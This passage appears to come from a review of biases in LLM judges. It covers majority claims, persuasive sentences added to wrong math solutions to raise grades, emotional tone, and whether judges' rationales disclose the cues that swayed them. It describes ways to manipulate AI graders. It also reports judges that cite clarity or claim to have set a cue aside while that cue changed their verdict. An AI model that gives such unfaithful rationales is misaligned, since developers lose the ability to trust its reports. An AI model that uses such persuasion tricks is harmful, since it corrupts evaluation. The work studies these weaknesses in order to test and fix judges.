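| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 7 points | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 9 points | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 5 points | 4 |

None of the 2026 judges has a bias here by Lukassen and colleagues' rule, but GPT-6.1 Sol is the only one whose confidence interval is entirely below the threshold of 5 verdicts in 100. The other four still moved towards the claimed majority. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, changed about 15 verdicts in 100, roughly 12 towards the named answer and 3 away from it. GPT-4o changed about 8, split evenly between the two directions, which looks like noise.

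The size of the claimed majority had some effect. When it rose from 60% to 90%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness rate fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and the median rate of the 2026 judges fell from 0.93 to 0.89. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed.

The typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, were much easier to sway. Majority claims biased five of the eight, and the excess reached 27 for a model called Clef. These results also bear on whether the bias comes from obeying instructions. A request to such a model separates the material to be judged from the question about it. Lukassen and colleagues put the majority claim in the material, so it swayed these models without being part of their instructions.

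Lukassen and colleagues also put the claim in its own field, labeled as a note. For Clef, the average rise in the probability of the named answer fell from 0.26 to 0.07, as one would expect if the model had failed to distinguish the claim from the rest of the prompt. For Jev, another of these models, the rise was 0.17 without the label and 0.20 with it.

Yin and colleagues tested majority claims on 500 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. With the claim present, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the better answer in 95.4% of cases, Gemma 4 26B in 90.2% and GPT-OSS-120B in 88.4%. The researchers did not report accuracy without the claim, but even if the claim caused all of Claude Opus 4.6's errors, it made fewer than 5 in 100 of that model's verdicts wrong.

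However, the pairs were probably easy to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that people agree with each other's preferences a little over 80% of the time, so a judge can match human votes in 95% of cases only if most pairs have a clear winner. Majority claims mainly change a judge's verdict when two answers are close in quality, and this test seems to have had few such pairs.

### Majority claims inside a wrong solution

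*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what someone could achieve by adding persuasive sentences to an answer when they cannot edit the judge's instructions. A student might try this when a model grades their exam.

They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. People then checked that each solution had a traceable line of reasoning. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5 for correctness, with and without an added sentence. There were seven kinds of sentence:

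- majority, such as a claim that about 93% of people agree with the solution
- consistency, which claims that the judge approved similar work before
- flattery of the judge's expertise
- reciprocity, which asks for fairness in return for the writer's effort
- pity for the writer's difficult circumstances
- authority, such as an expert who has checked the solution
- identity, which tells the judge that a model that values logic will agree

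Hwang and colleagues report detailed results for four judges on the six benchmarks, which gives 24 cases for each technique. Reciprocity raised the average score in 23 cases and consistency in 22, but the majority claim did so in only 11. They counted any rise as a success, however small, so a sentence with no effect would succeed about half the time, and the majority claim did no better than that.

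The reported average increase of 1.41% from the majority claim includes only the cases in which the score rose. Over all 24 cases, the claim lowered scores by about 0.7%, while the authority sentence raised them by about 1.5%. Most of the fall comes from GPT-4o, which scored solutions with a majority claim 2.6% to 6.5% lower on all six benchmarks. The reasoning model o4-mini showed a larger drop on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, where the average score it gave fell from 1.37 to 1.13. On the harder AMC competition questions, its average rose slightly.

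These solutions are wrong, and a grader may fairly mark down an attempt at manipulation, so a lower score is not a mistake in the same sense as a higher one. But a judge that penalizes claims of majority support would presumably also penalize a correct solution that contained one. Hwang and colleagues tested only wrong solutions, so they did not check this.

The majority claim had more effect when combined with an authority claim. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, each sentence raised scores by about 1.4% on its own, but together they raised scores by about 6.4%. The experiment had no neutral control, such as a pair of neutral sentences, so it is unclear whether the additional text contributed to the larger increase.

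The same judge also compared 100 pairs of solutions, with the persuasive sentence always on the same side. The majority claim raised that side's win rate from 36% to 41%. The other side's rate also rose, from 41% to 42%, because the judge declared fewer ties. The claim seems to have turned some ties into wins without reversing many of the judge's other decisions. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the inflation, because the judge included the persuasive language in its justification.

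These results differ sharply from the effects of majority claims in the instructions, which fits the idea that judges give more weight to text from whoever runs the evaluation. But the tasks also differ, and a crowd's opinion is poor evidence about an arithmetic error. Wang and colleagues' judges mostly resisted majority claims on factual questions too. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to put the same claim in both places for the same pair of answers.

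### Judges that debate each other

Some developers use a panel of models, hoping they will correct each other. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether panels resist bias better than a single judge. In one arrangement, a judge scored both answers, a critic challenged its judgment, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. In another arrangement, several judges worked separately, and a meta-judge either selected the best judgment or wrote its own. Every model on the panel received the majority claim.

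Debate made the verdicts less stable. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model as both judge and critic, the robustness rate on CALM's alignment set was 0.689 before the debate, 0.645 after one round and 0.626 after three. With DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, the rate fell to 0.592 after one round and then rose only to 0.608. Meta-judges did better than debate. They were about as biased as a single judge when they selected a judgment, and less biased when they wrote their own.

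Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their figures do not establish this for majority claims because they did not run the same debate twice without the claim. A critic instructed to disagree will make verdicts less repeatable whatever the prompt contains. The robustness rates for answer order, answer length and step-by-step prompting fell by similar amounts after the first round, as would happen if debate mainly added noise. The share of verdicts that moved towards the claimed majority would help distinguish bias from noise.

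### Why newer judges resist the claim

The simplest explanation is that the models have improved. Lukassen and colleagues' comparison supports this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since every 2026 judge saw the same prompts as it did and changed far fewer verdicts. But GPT-4 had already ignored the claimed majority in CoBBLEr, and GPT-4o resisted it well in Wang and colleagues' test and completely in Lukassen and colleagues'. The drop from an excess of 30 for Claude 3.5 to 6 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 looks like progress within one family, but nobody has rerun Claude 3.5 with the newer setup, which places the claim after the answers instead of in the system prompt.

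Easier items may explain Yin and colleagues' high scores, but not the gap between old and new judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test, where the items were identical. Those items are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. A model that remembered which answers people preferred would be less likely to be swayed by a claim about the majority. Memorization is unlikely to be the main reason, because the 2026 judges still chose the preferred answer in only 72% to 80% of cases without any cue.

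The newer judges may also have learned to recognize the test. CALM's sentence about what 90% of people believe has been public since 2024, and it looks odd at the end of a request for an impartial verdict. Claude Sonnet 5.5's remark that popularity does not measure accuracy is consistent with either recognizing the test or reasoning about the claim. The effect of the percentage counts slightly against recognition, because a judge that recognizes the test should ignore the majority claim whatever the number.

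Better general knowledge is not enough to make a judge resist a majority claim. Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself on the same prompts. Unlike Qwen3.8-27B, they give no explanation before the verdict, so writing one may help a judge ignore the claim. Their additional training could account for the difference equally well, and Lukassen and colleagues' design cannot separate the two possible causes.

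Vote counts would test recognition better than a sentence about what people believe, because they are a more natural cue. The prompt could show them beside the answers, as a website might, with 27 votes for one and 243 for the other. If the sentence doesn't sway the newer judges but the vote counts do, the judges have learned to discount a particular wording. In that case, a developer whose evaluation data include real votes should remove them before the judge sees the answers.

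## Emotional tone: the same content in a different mood

A claimed majority usually does not change the 2026 judges' verdicts, but an emotional tone changes them about as often as it changes GPT-4o's. It is harder to tell whether the effect of tone is a bias, because changing the tone changes the answer itself.

### Mood, confidence, politeness and flattery

A sentiment cue gives an answer an emotional tone while keeping its facts, steps and conclusion. Suppose someone asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 2:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes.

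| Tone | Answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The trip takes 95 minutes, which is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 2:40 is 3:40, and 35 minutes later it is 4:15. The train arrives at 4:15. |
| Cheerful | What a fun one! The trip takes 95 minutes, which is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 2:40 is 3:40, and 35 minutes later it's 4:15. Hooray, the train arrives at 4:15! |
| Sad | The trip takes 95 long minutes, which is 1 hour and 35 minutes. An hour lost after 2:40 makes it 3:40, and 35 more slip away until 4:15. The train arrives, too late for joy, at 4:15. |
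| Angry | It's 95 minutes, so 1 hour and 35 minutes, obviously! One hour after 2:40 is 3:40, and 35 minutes later it's 4:15. The train arrives at 4:15, so stop asking! |
| Fearful | Oh no, the trip takes 95 minutes, which is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 2:40 is 3:40, and then, I dread to say it, 35 minutes later it's 4:15. The train arrives at 4:15, heaven help us. |

Confidence is how certain the writer sounds, and Yin and colleagues test it as a separate cue. It can be weak evidence of correctness, since people are usually surer of what they know. Politeness is how the writer treats the reader. Flattery is praise for the judge, such as the compliments on the grader's expertise in Hwang and colleagues' persuasion study.

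These properties are hard to separate. The angry answer above is also rude and sounds very confident, while the fearful one sounds unsure. In the sad one, "an hour lost" could suggest subtraction, which makes it slightly less clear. A judge that rejects the angry answer may be reacting to the rudeness alone. A tester could check this by directing the anger at the railway company instead of the reader.

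### What CALM found

Ye and colleagues rewrote the better answer in each pair in each of the four tones and, separately, did the same with the worse answer. The table shows each judge's robustness rate over all these rewrites, its consistency rate, and the excess per 100 verdicts. The last two columns split the robustness rate by which answer was rewritten.

| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess | Tone on better answer | Tone on worse answer |
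|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.4% | 99.8% | 19.4 | 69% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 99.8% | 29.9 | 42% | 98% |
| GLM-4 | 67.9% | 97.0% | 29.1 | 43% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.0% | 99.9% | 33.9 | 35% | 97% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 65.3% | 99.0% | 33.7 | 39% | 91% |
| Qwen2 | 65.1% | 99.4% | 34.3 | 39% | 91% |

The average excess is 30 verdicts in 100, compared with 11 for invented citations, even though the answers in these pairs are easier to tell apart. Chance explains almost none of it, because the judges nearly always repeated their verdicts on the original prompts.

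GPT-4o's robustness rate of about 70% is the average of two very different results. It kept 98% of its verdicts when the worse answer had the emotional tone and 42% when the better answer did. If the tone had just made the judges guess at random, they would have kept about half of their verdicts in the second case. Five of the six kept fewer than half, so the tone often reversed their preference.

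As with citations, a single tendency to reject the answer with the cue can explain both results. These judges nearly always chose the better answer when neither answer was emotional. Adding the tone to the better answer could therefore change almost every verdict, while adding it to the worse one could correct only a few mistakes. Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall when the better answer was emotional and to rise when the worse one was.

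This also limits how large the excess can be. Suppose a judge always rejects the emotional answer. It then reverses every verdict that was originally right when the better answer is emotional, and every verdict that was originally wrong when the worse answer is emotional. Each original verdict is tested twice and reversed once, so exactly half of the verdicts change. If the judge is otherwise perfectly consistent, its excess is 50. An excess of 30 or more is therefore at least 60% of what this judge would show.

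### The same test in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test with the 150 questions that have tone rewrites in CALM's released file. The table's last column gives the average share of verdicts for the answer that was not rewritten (50% means no preference).

| Judge | Excess (95% interval) | Accuracy, no added tone | Tone on worse answer | Tone on better answer | Verdicts for the answer without added tone |
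|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 17 (14–21) | 87% | 82% | 71% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 30 (27–33) | 99% | 99% | 38% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 (35–41) | 94% | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 (26–31) | 97% | 98% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (28–33) | 98% | 99% | 38% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 (32–38) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 (32–37) | 99% | 99% | 30% | 84.5% |

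All seven judges are biased by Lukassen and colleagues' rule. GPT-6.1 Sol was affected most, choosing the answer without the added tone 90% of the time. A model trained with GPT-6.1 Sol's judgments as the reward would probably learn to avoid emotional wording.

GPT-4o's excess is 30 in both studies despite their different setups, so comparing the studies is safer here than in the distraction test. The Claude family shows little sign of progress, with an excess of 34 for Claude 3.5 in 2024 and 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least affected, but it was also the worst at telling the two answers apart when no tone was added.

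The eight typed decision models, which write no explanation, had an excess of 24 to 39, close to the range for the 2026 LLM judges. Writing an explanation first, which may help a judge resist a claimed majority, does not seem to help it resist emotional tone.

Adding an emotional tone to the better answer also reversed about half of the verdicts that the typed decision models had given with a probability above 0.9. A hint as weak as tone should not reverse such confident verdicts, so either the models give tone far too much weight or the rewriting made the answers considerably worse.

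Lukassen and colleagues find that the choice of prompt explains 90% of the variation in these changes, but that figure combines several effects. Half of the prompts have the tone on the worse answer, where almost no verdict can change, so some of the 90% must come from that placement. The rest must come from differences between tones and between individual rewrites. Analyzing only the rewrites of better answers would show how much the individual rewrites matter.

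### Which tones do the most harm

Cheerfulness does the least harm in both studies. The table gives the median robustness rate for each tone when the better answer was written in that tone.

| Tone | CALM's six judges | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 73% | 56% | 67% |
| Sad | 31% | 25% | 31% |
| Angry | 32% | 20% | 38% |
| Fearful | 27% | 24% | 27% |

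The gap between cheerfulness and the other tones is large and consistent, but the other three do not rank in a consistent order. Ye and colleagues conclude that fear has the greatest effect, but Claude 3.5's verdicts stayed the same 26% of the time with each of the three, and GPT-4o's changed most often when the tone was angry. Anger also impaired the 2026 judges the most.

Judges rejected sad and fearful explanations almost as often as angry ones, even though a sad or fearful explanation need not insult anyone. This is some evidence that rudeness is not the main cause. It may matter more that the emotion doesn't suit the task, since arithmetic gives no reason for grief or panic.

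### A sentiment set scored by accuracy

Yin and colleagues' results look much better. On their 500 sentiment items, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 86.4% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 86.2% and Gemma 4 26B 78.9%. These results don't show that the three judges resist tone better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

These accuracy figures measure correct choices made with the tone present, unlike an excess, which measures verdicts that changed when the tone was added. As with their authority benchmark, Yin and colleagues report no accuracy for the same items without the cue, so the size of the tone's effect is unknown.

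The tasks also differ. Yin and colleagues use multiple-choice science questions and ask for the most factually accurate option, so a judge can decide on the facts, whereas both of CALM's answers reach the correct result. Yin and colleagues also describe sentiment bias as a preference for positive wording, while CALM's judges usually rejected emotional wording, including cheerful wording. A judge that tends to reject cheerful wording would do well on a test in which the wrong options sound pleasant.

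Even within one study, accuracy depends heavily on which answer has the emotional tone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 98% when the worse answer had it and 42% when the better one did, or 70% across both cases. A single accuracy figure for "sentiment" therefore means little without the placement and a baseline.

### Is tone part of an answer's quality?

The effect can be called a bias because the rewrites preserve the content. An explanation that was better before the rewrite contains the same facts and steps afterwards, so the judge should still prefer it.

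Both answers in these pairs are correct, and one is better only because it is clearer, more coherent and more satisfying to the user. Rewriting it in an angry tone can remove some of those advantages, but the label stays the same. GPT-6.1 Sol's 18% accuracy therefore measures how often it agrees with a ranking that was made before the rewrite and that nobody has rechecked since.

In an example from Ye and colleagues, the judge reasonably objects to an angry tone, because it was told to consider helpfulness and insulting the reader is unhelpful. The question is whether "laughter" belongs on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 first preferred a formal answer to a chatty one. When the formal answer was rewritten to sound angry, ending with "Get it right!", Claude still called it more technically precise but chose the chatty one, because "the confrontational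 tone might be off-putting to some users".

In the same case, the judge also missed a factual error. Both the calm and the angry version claim that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". The word is not on the page, as both versions conclude, but their explanation is wrong, and Claude 3.5 called it accurate both times. The chatty answer only hints at the same mistake, so a careful judge might have preferred it from the start.

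Models also seem to treat tone as a bias when asked about it directly. Ye and colleagues tested whether models can name the bias a prompt might cause. GPT-4-Turbo identified emotional tone in 96% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 72%. This does not prove that reacting to tone is wrong, since a model can recognize a common type of bias without being able to tell whether it applies in a given case.

Verdict changes on cheerful rewrites are the most likely to reflect real bias. The weaker answers in CALM are often quite bad. One is the slangy answer about the price of a pen, and another calls a longer walk across a zoo "an elongated duration of ambulation". People would probably not often prefer these to a clear explanation in a cheerful voice. Yet the median 2026 judge changed its verdict on 44% of the cheerful rewrites of better answers. Some of those rewrites may be too gushing to follow easily,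 but a cheerful tone alone is normal in teaching.

### Tone and judgments of correctness

Lukassen and colleagues found more direct evidence of bias when they asked the typed decision models about each criterion separately. The emotional tone lowered the average probability of the rewritten answer by 0.26 on helpfulness and 0.25 on accuracy, but by only 0.14 on creativity. The drop on accuracy suggests bias because rudeness may make an answer less helpful, but it doesn't make its facts less accurate.

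The test has two weaknesses. The request about accuracy still began with an instruction to choose the assistant that answers the question better, so it did not ask about accuracy alone. And because CALM's two answers are equally correct, a model forced to choose the more accurate one has to rely on something else, such as its overall impression. The result shows that tone influences this forced choice, but not that tone would make the models choose a wrong answer over a right one. Lukassen and colleagues did not ask the LLM judges about separate criteria.

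Whether a change caused by tone counts as bias should therefore depend on what the judge has to assess. Any such change is a bias if the judge is assessing correctness, but if it is assessing overall quality, the change is a bias only where it differs from how the readers whose preferences it is supposed to predict would react. CALM's prompt is about overall quality, so an excess of 38 measures how sensitive GPT-6.1 Sol is to tone, but not how much of that sensitivity is unjustified.

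### Two tests that would help

For judges that grade exams, a rubric that covers only correctness would make tone irrelevant to the score. The simplest method is to score each answer separately. All five answers about the train should get full marks, and a judge that deducts a mark for anger is biased.

Testing a pairwise judge requires pairs in which one answer is wrong. For the train example, the wrong answer could be 3:35, the result of adding 95 to 240 as if an hour had 100 minutes. The tester would write the correct answer in each tone and keep the wrong one neutral. A judge that prefers a calm 3:35 to an angry 4:15 has made a mistake, even if one thinks anger should count against an answer. Yin and colleagues' sentiment set already has the right kind of rubric, and rerunning it with neutral options would provide the missing baseline.

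This test cannot explain CALM's results, because its judges were asked to consider more than correctness. Human ratings of the rewritten answers can help explain those results. Readers would compare the same pairs as the judges, under the same instructions. Some pairs would include the original better answer, and others would include an emotional version of it.

When the better answer carried the tone, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 18%, a drop of 76 percentage points. If the share of readers who prefer the better answer fell from 90% to 50%, then 40 points of the judge's drop would match a loss of quality that readers also perceive, and the other 36 would be bias. If readers' preferences hardly changed, nearly all of the drop would be bias. Each tone needs its own comparison with readers, since they may mind anger and welcome cheerfulness.

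In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) made a similar comparison for a different task. They took short descriptions of personal conflicts and added an emotion to each, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models and four people then rated how morally acceptable the behavior was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Negative emotions lowered the average rating for five of the seven models, by as much as 1.15 points for Qwen-3-8B, but raised it by 0.25 points for the people.

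GPT-5.1's ratings shifted about as much as people's did. They rose by 0.12 with positive emotions and fell by 0.24 with negative ones, whereas people's ratings rose on average with negative emotions. The human baseline is uncertain, because negative emotions lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85. The people also rated only 100 situations, and each person saw all three versions, which could have revealed the purpose of the study.

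A test of CALM's rewrites would need many more readers, each of whom should see only one version of a given answer. Lukassen and colleagues suggest using rewrites that are as clear as the original, and readers could identify these by rating the clarity of each version. If LLM judges still reject the emotional version when readers find it just as clear and helpful, the remaining effect is a bias against its tone.

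## Whether the judge's rationale mentions the cue

When Claude 3.5 rejected the angry explanation of the dictionary page, its rationale included the confrontational tone as a reason. A developer who read that rationale would have known what changed the verdict. The acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that name the cue as a reason for the verdict. It depends heavily on what the tester counts as naming the cue and which rationales they include.

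### Four ways to treat a cue

Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, with a note that an expert wrote the second. It picks the second.

| Treatment of the cue | Sample rationale |
|---|---|
| Named as a reason | "Response 2 is better because an expert in the field wrote it." |
| Named and set aside | "An expert wrote Response 2, but I compared only the explanations, and Response 2 is clearer." |
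| Hinted at | "Response 2 is more authoritative." |
| Absent | "Response 2 is clearer and more complete." |

A rationale counts towards the acknowledgment rate only if it names the cue as a reason. A rationale that says the judge disregarded the cue can be true or false. If the judge switches to Response 1 when the note is removed, its claim to have compared only the explanations is false. Such a claim is arguably worse than not mentioning the note, because it can falsely reassure the reader that the note had no effect.

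Rationales that only hint at the cue are the hardest to classify. "More authoritative" could refer to the note or to confident prose, and "well referenced" could refer to an invented citation or to sources the answer already had. A tester can compare how often the same phrase appears in rationales written with and without the cue. If "authoritative" appears in 10% of rationales without the note and 25% with it, the note probably accounts for about 15 percentage points, but the tester can't tell which rationales it affected.

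The choice of rationales matters just as much. Suppose a cue changes 20 verdicts in 100, and the rationale names it in 8 of those 20 cases and in 4 of the other 80. The overall acknowledgment rate is 12%, which sounds very low. But the judge named the cue in 40% of the cases where the verdict changed. If 5 of the 20 changes were due to chance, the figure could be as high as 8 out of 15, or 53%. The 4 mentions in unchanged cases need a separate count, since Hase and Potts' standard also forbids claiming an influence that did not exist. (Some of the 4 may still be true, because a cue can strengthen a preference the judge already had.)

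### Who decides whether a rationale names the cue

Matching against a keyword list takes little compute and gives the same result every time. However, it misses paraphrases such as "the specialist's answer" and does not distinguish a cue given as a reason from one mentioned in passing. These limitations probably explain why Young's two methods gave such different disclosure rates for the professor hint.

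People can make that distinction, but they are slow, and a person who knows that the verdict changed may mistake a vague phrase for an acknowledgment of the cue. The tester should therefore not tell them whether the verdict changed.

A model can label far more rationales than a person can. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how well DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with human annotators when labeling reasoning traces on questions about social stereotypes. One label was whether the model that wrote the trace acknowledged its own possible bias, as in "I should be careful not to assume based on stereotypes." Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.64 and 0.84 for labels such as overthinking, but only between 0.30 and 0.46 for acknowledging bias and one other label.

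However, kappa can be low for rare labels even when coders agree on most rationales. If two coders each find 5 acknowledgments in 100 rationales and share 2 of them, they agree on 94 rationales, but kappa is only 0.37. Both would still report a rate of 5%. Their disagreement would matter more if the tester looked only at changed verdicts, since the coders might differ on most of those cases. Mentions of a planted label should be easier to code than general awareness of bias, because the coder knows what to look for.

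*Faithful or Fabricated?* describes a method that needs no coder. Its judges compare a summary written by a language model with one from an older extraction program, sometimes with the two source labels swapped. A program converts each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for a description of each label. An explanation scores 1 if it is closer to the description of the label that the swap favors, 0 if it is closer to the other, and 0.5 if neither is closer. A separate measure, explanation drift, compares the explanation given with swapped labels to the one given with no labels:

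drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Drift is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Both measures can detect hints that a keyword list would miss.

Both measures also need baselines. An explanation that praises fluent writing may resemble a description of a language model even when the prompt has no labels, and a judge may word its explanation differently when it receives the same prompt twice. The measures also cover only comparisons in which the verdict stayed the same, so they can show that labels change the wording of a judge's explanation, but not whether the explanation mentions a label that changed the verdict.

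### No mention in 3,400 rationales

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5 (a collection of Reddit forum answers) and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. The table gives the net shift, in percentage points, towards the first label in each row when the labels were swapped.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
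|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown source | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

The table covers 17 comparisons, each with two runs of 100 pairs, so the judges wrote 3,400 rationales. None of the rationales mentioned a label. The judges justified their choices by citing qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

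Ten of the 17 shifts are 7 points or less, and any one of these may be noise. A net shift of 4 points could come from 4 changed verdicts that all went the same way, which would happen by chance one time in eight. If 21 verdicts changed, 14 towards the human label and 7 away, the net shift would be 7 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 19% of the time. But all 17 shifts favor the newer date or the more credible-sounding source, which would be very unlikely if the labels had no effect, even though the comparisons reuse the same pairs.

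### How much there was to disclose

Marioriyad and colleagues averaged the acknowledgment rate over all rationales, including those for verdicts that the labels did not change. A rate of zero may therefore fall much less than 100 points short of full disclosure.

The net shift gives a minimum for the number of verdicts that the labels changed. For the expert label, GPT-4o's net shift of 18 points means that at least 18 of the 100 pairs got different verdicts in the two runs. When two verdicts on a pair differ, at least one of them must also differ from the verdict the judge would have given without labels. The labels therefore changed at least 18 of 200 verdicts, or 9%, so even a completely candid judge might have had an acknowledgment rate of only 9%. GPT-4o's rate of zero is below that. For a shift of 4 points, however, the minimum is 2%, and a rate of zero is little evidence that a judge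 lacks candor.

The true number of changed verdicts could be much higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. An extra run without labels would show which verdicts changed, and the tester could then calculate the acknowledgment rate for those alone. The prompt template allows such a run, but neither paper reports results from one.

The output format also discourages acknowledgment. The brief reason that follows the verdict has room for only one or two factors, and a label that decides a close comparison may not be among the most important. The prompt for explanations also lists correctness and clarity as criteria, so a judge that cites clarity is partly just following instructions. Asking for every factor that affected the choice would be a fairer test of whether the judge discloses the cue. Marioriyad and colleagues used the same format throughout, so their results cannot show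 how much it reduces acknowledgment.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

The sequel by Marioriyad and colleagues, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added four judges and labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, and replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o's shifts for dates and for the expert label are identical to those in the first paper, so they probably come from the same runs and do not independently confirm the earlier results.

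The table gives the acknowledgment rate for the factual explanations. No judge ever mentioned gender, which also had little effect on the verdicts.

| Judge | Source | Date | Age | Ethnicity | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 0% | 7% |
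| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5% | 46% | 8% | 25% | 58% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 57% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The average over all judges and labels is about 10%, but nearly all of it comes from Gemma and Qwen3. The other four judges average about 1%.

Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that closed commercial models suppress mentions of the labels, while models with downloadable weights sometimes reveal them. The evidence for this is weak, because Llama's weights are also downloadable, yet its rates are much closer to GPT-4o's than to Qwen3's. Gemma and Qwen3 are the newest of the six, so their age could explain the difference just as well. Neither paper tested a judge released in 2026.

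The judges acknowledged the labels much less often with short stories. Qwen3's acknowledgment rate for education labels fell from 76% to 13%, and Gemma's from 58% to 6.5%. Yet education labels shifted Qwen3's verdicts on stories by 74 points, so they changed at least 37% of its verdicts. Even if every mention occurred in those cases, Qwen3 acknowledged the label in at most about a third of them. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 71 points towards stories dated 2025, and it never mentioned a date. This is the clearest case of an unacknowledged cue in either paper, because the shift is too large to be noise and means the date changed at least 35% of the verdicts.

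Marioriyad and colleagues think judges rely more on unspoken shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended. Another possible reason judges leave a label unmentioned is that citing it seems reasonable only in certain tasks. A judge can sensibly write that an educated author is more likely to answer a scientific question correctly, but the same remark would look odd in a review of a ghost story. The judge might therefore leave it out of the review even if the label influenced both verdicts equally.

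### Labels that judges mention but do not follow

Ethnicity labels produced the reverse pattern. Qwen3 mentioned them in 46% of its rationales on explanations, but its net shift was only 3 points, towards the answer with the "White" label. Gemma mentioned them in 25% and showed no net shift.

These mentions may not present the cue as a reason for the verdict. The first paper counted rationales that did, but the second counted any explicit reference to the cue, so it would include a rationale that called the author's ethnicity irrelevant. Its example of an acknowledgment, "the expert author provides more detailed reasoning", is also ambiguous, since a judge could use the label just to identify the response. Neither paper states whether a keyword list, a person or a model did the scoring, which matters much more for a result of 46% than for a result of zero.

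The ethnicity labels may still have changed verdicts. If Qwen3 favored the "Black" label on some questions and the "White" label on others, the changes would have cancelled out in the net shift. Counting all the pairs whose verdict changed would help to settle this. If few did, rationales that gave ethnicity as a reason described an influence that did not exist, while those that mentioned it only to dismiss it were accurate.

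The paper adds to the confusion by describing an ideal judge as one with stable verdicts and, where relevant, a moderate or high acknowledgment rate. But a judge that the labels never influence has no influence to acknowledge, unless dismissing a label counts as acknowledgment. A high rate can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on what the judge writes about the label in its rationales.

### What judges wrote in CALM

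Ye and colleagues call a bias explicit when the judge's output openly states a preference, and implicit when it does not. Authority is their example of an explicit bias, because judges openly favored answers with citations, even fake ones. They illustrate this with individual cases and don't report how often it happens, and the cases support the distinction less well than they seem to.

In the authority case, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to an answer about extreme poverty after an invented web address was added to that answer. Ye and colleagues write that the judge cited the fake reference as its justification. However, the rationale cites the answer's "specific statistics from the World Bank", which were there before the address was added. The judge's first rationale, which favored the other answer, also described those statistics as helpful. The invented address contains the words "world-bank-data",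 so the later rationale may refer to the address indirectly, but it does not name it.

The majority example is closer to a real acknowledgment of the cue. GPT-4-Turbo compared two descriptions of the taste of fresh bread, with a prompt claiming that 70% of people believe Assistant B's is better. It chose B, based on "the evaluation criteria and general consensus". A strict human coder could reasonably count this as naming the majority as a reason, but a keyword search for "70%" or "people believe" would miss it.

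The same case is poor evidence that the claim changed which answer the judge preferred. In its first rationale, GPT-4-Turbo praised Assistant A for mentioning the aroma and the butter, and criticized Assistant B for explaining that it cannot taste. In the printed answers, Assistant B mentions the aroma and the butter, and Assistant A explains that it cannot taste. The judge therefore praised the same text in both runs. Either it confused the two assistants in the first run, or the answers were in the opposite order in that run.

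Ye and colleagues' example of an implicit bias involves an answer that GPT-4o wrote and then polished. GPT-4o gave the polished answer 7 when shown only the answer and 8 when also shown the conversation in which it had revised the draft. Neither rationale mentioned the revision. The example is not typical, because over the whole test GPT-4o's average score for polished answers was slightly lower with the conversation (7.20) than without it (7.44). The extra point may be chance, in which case the conversation had no effect for the rationale to mention.

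The angry dictionary answer remains CALM's best example of an explicit bias. An off-putting tone is a normal thing to criticize, so there is little reason for a judge's rationale to omit it.

### Thinking traces that mention the majority

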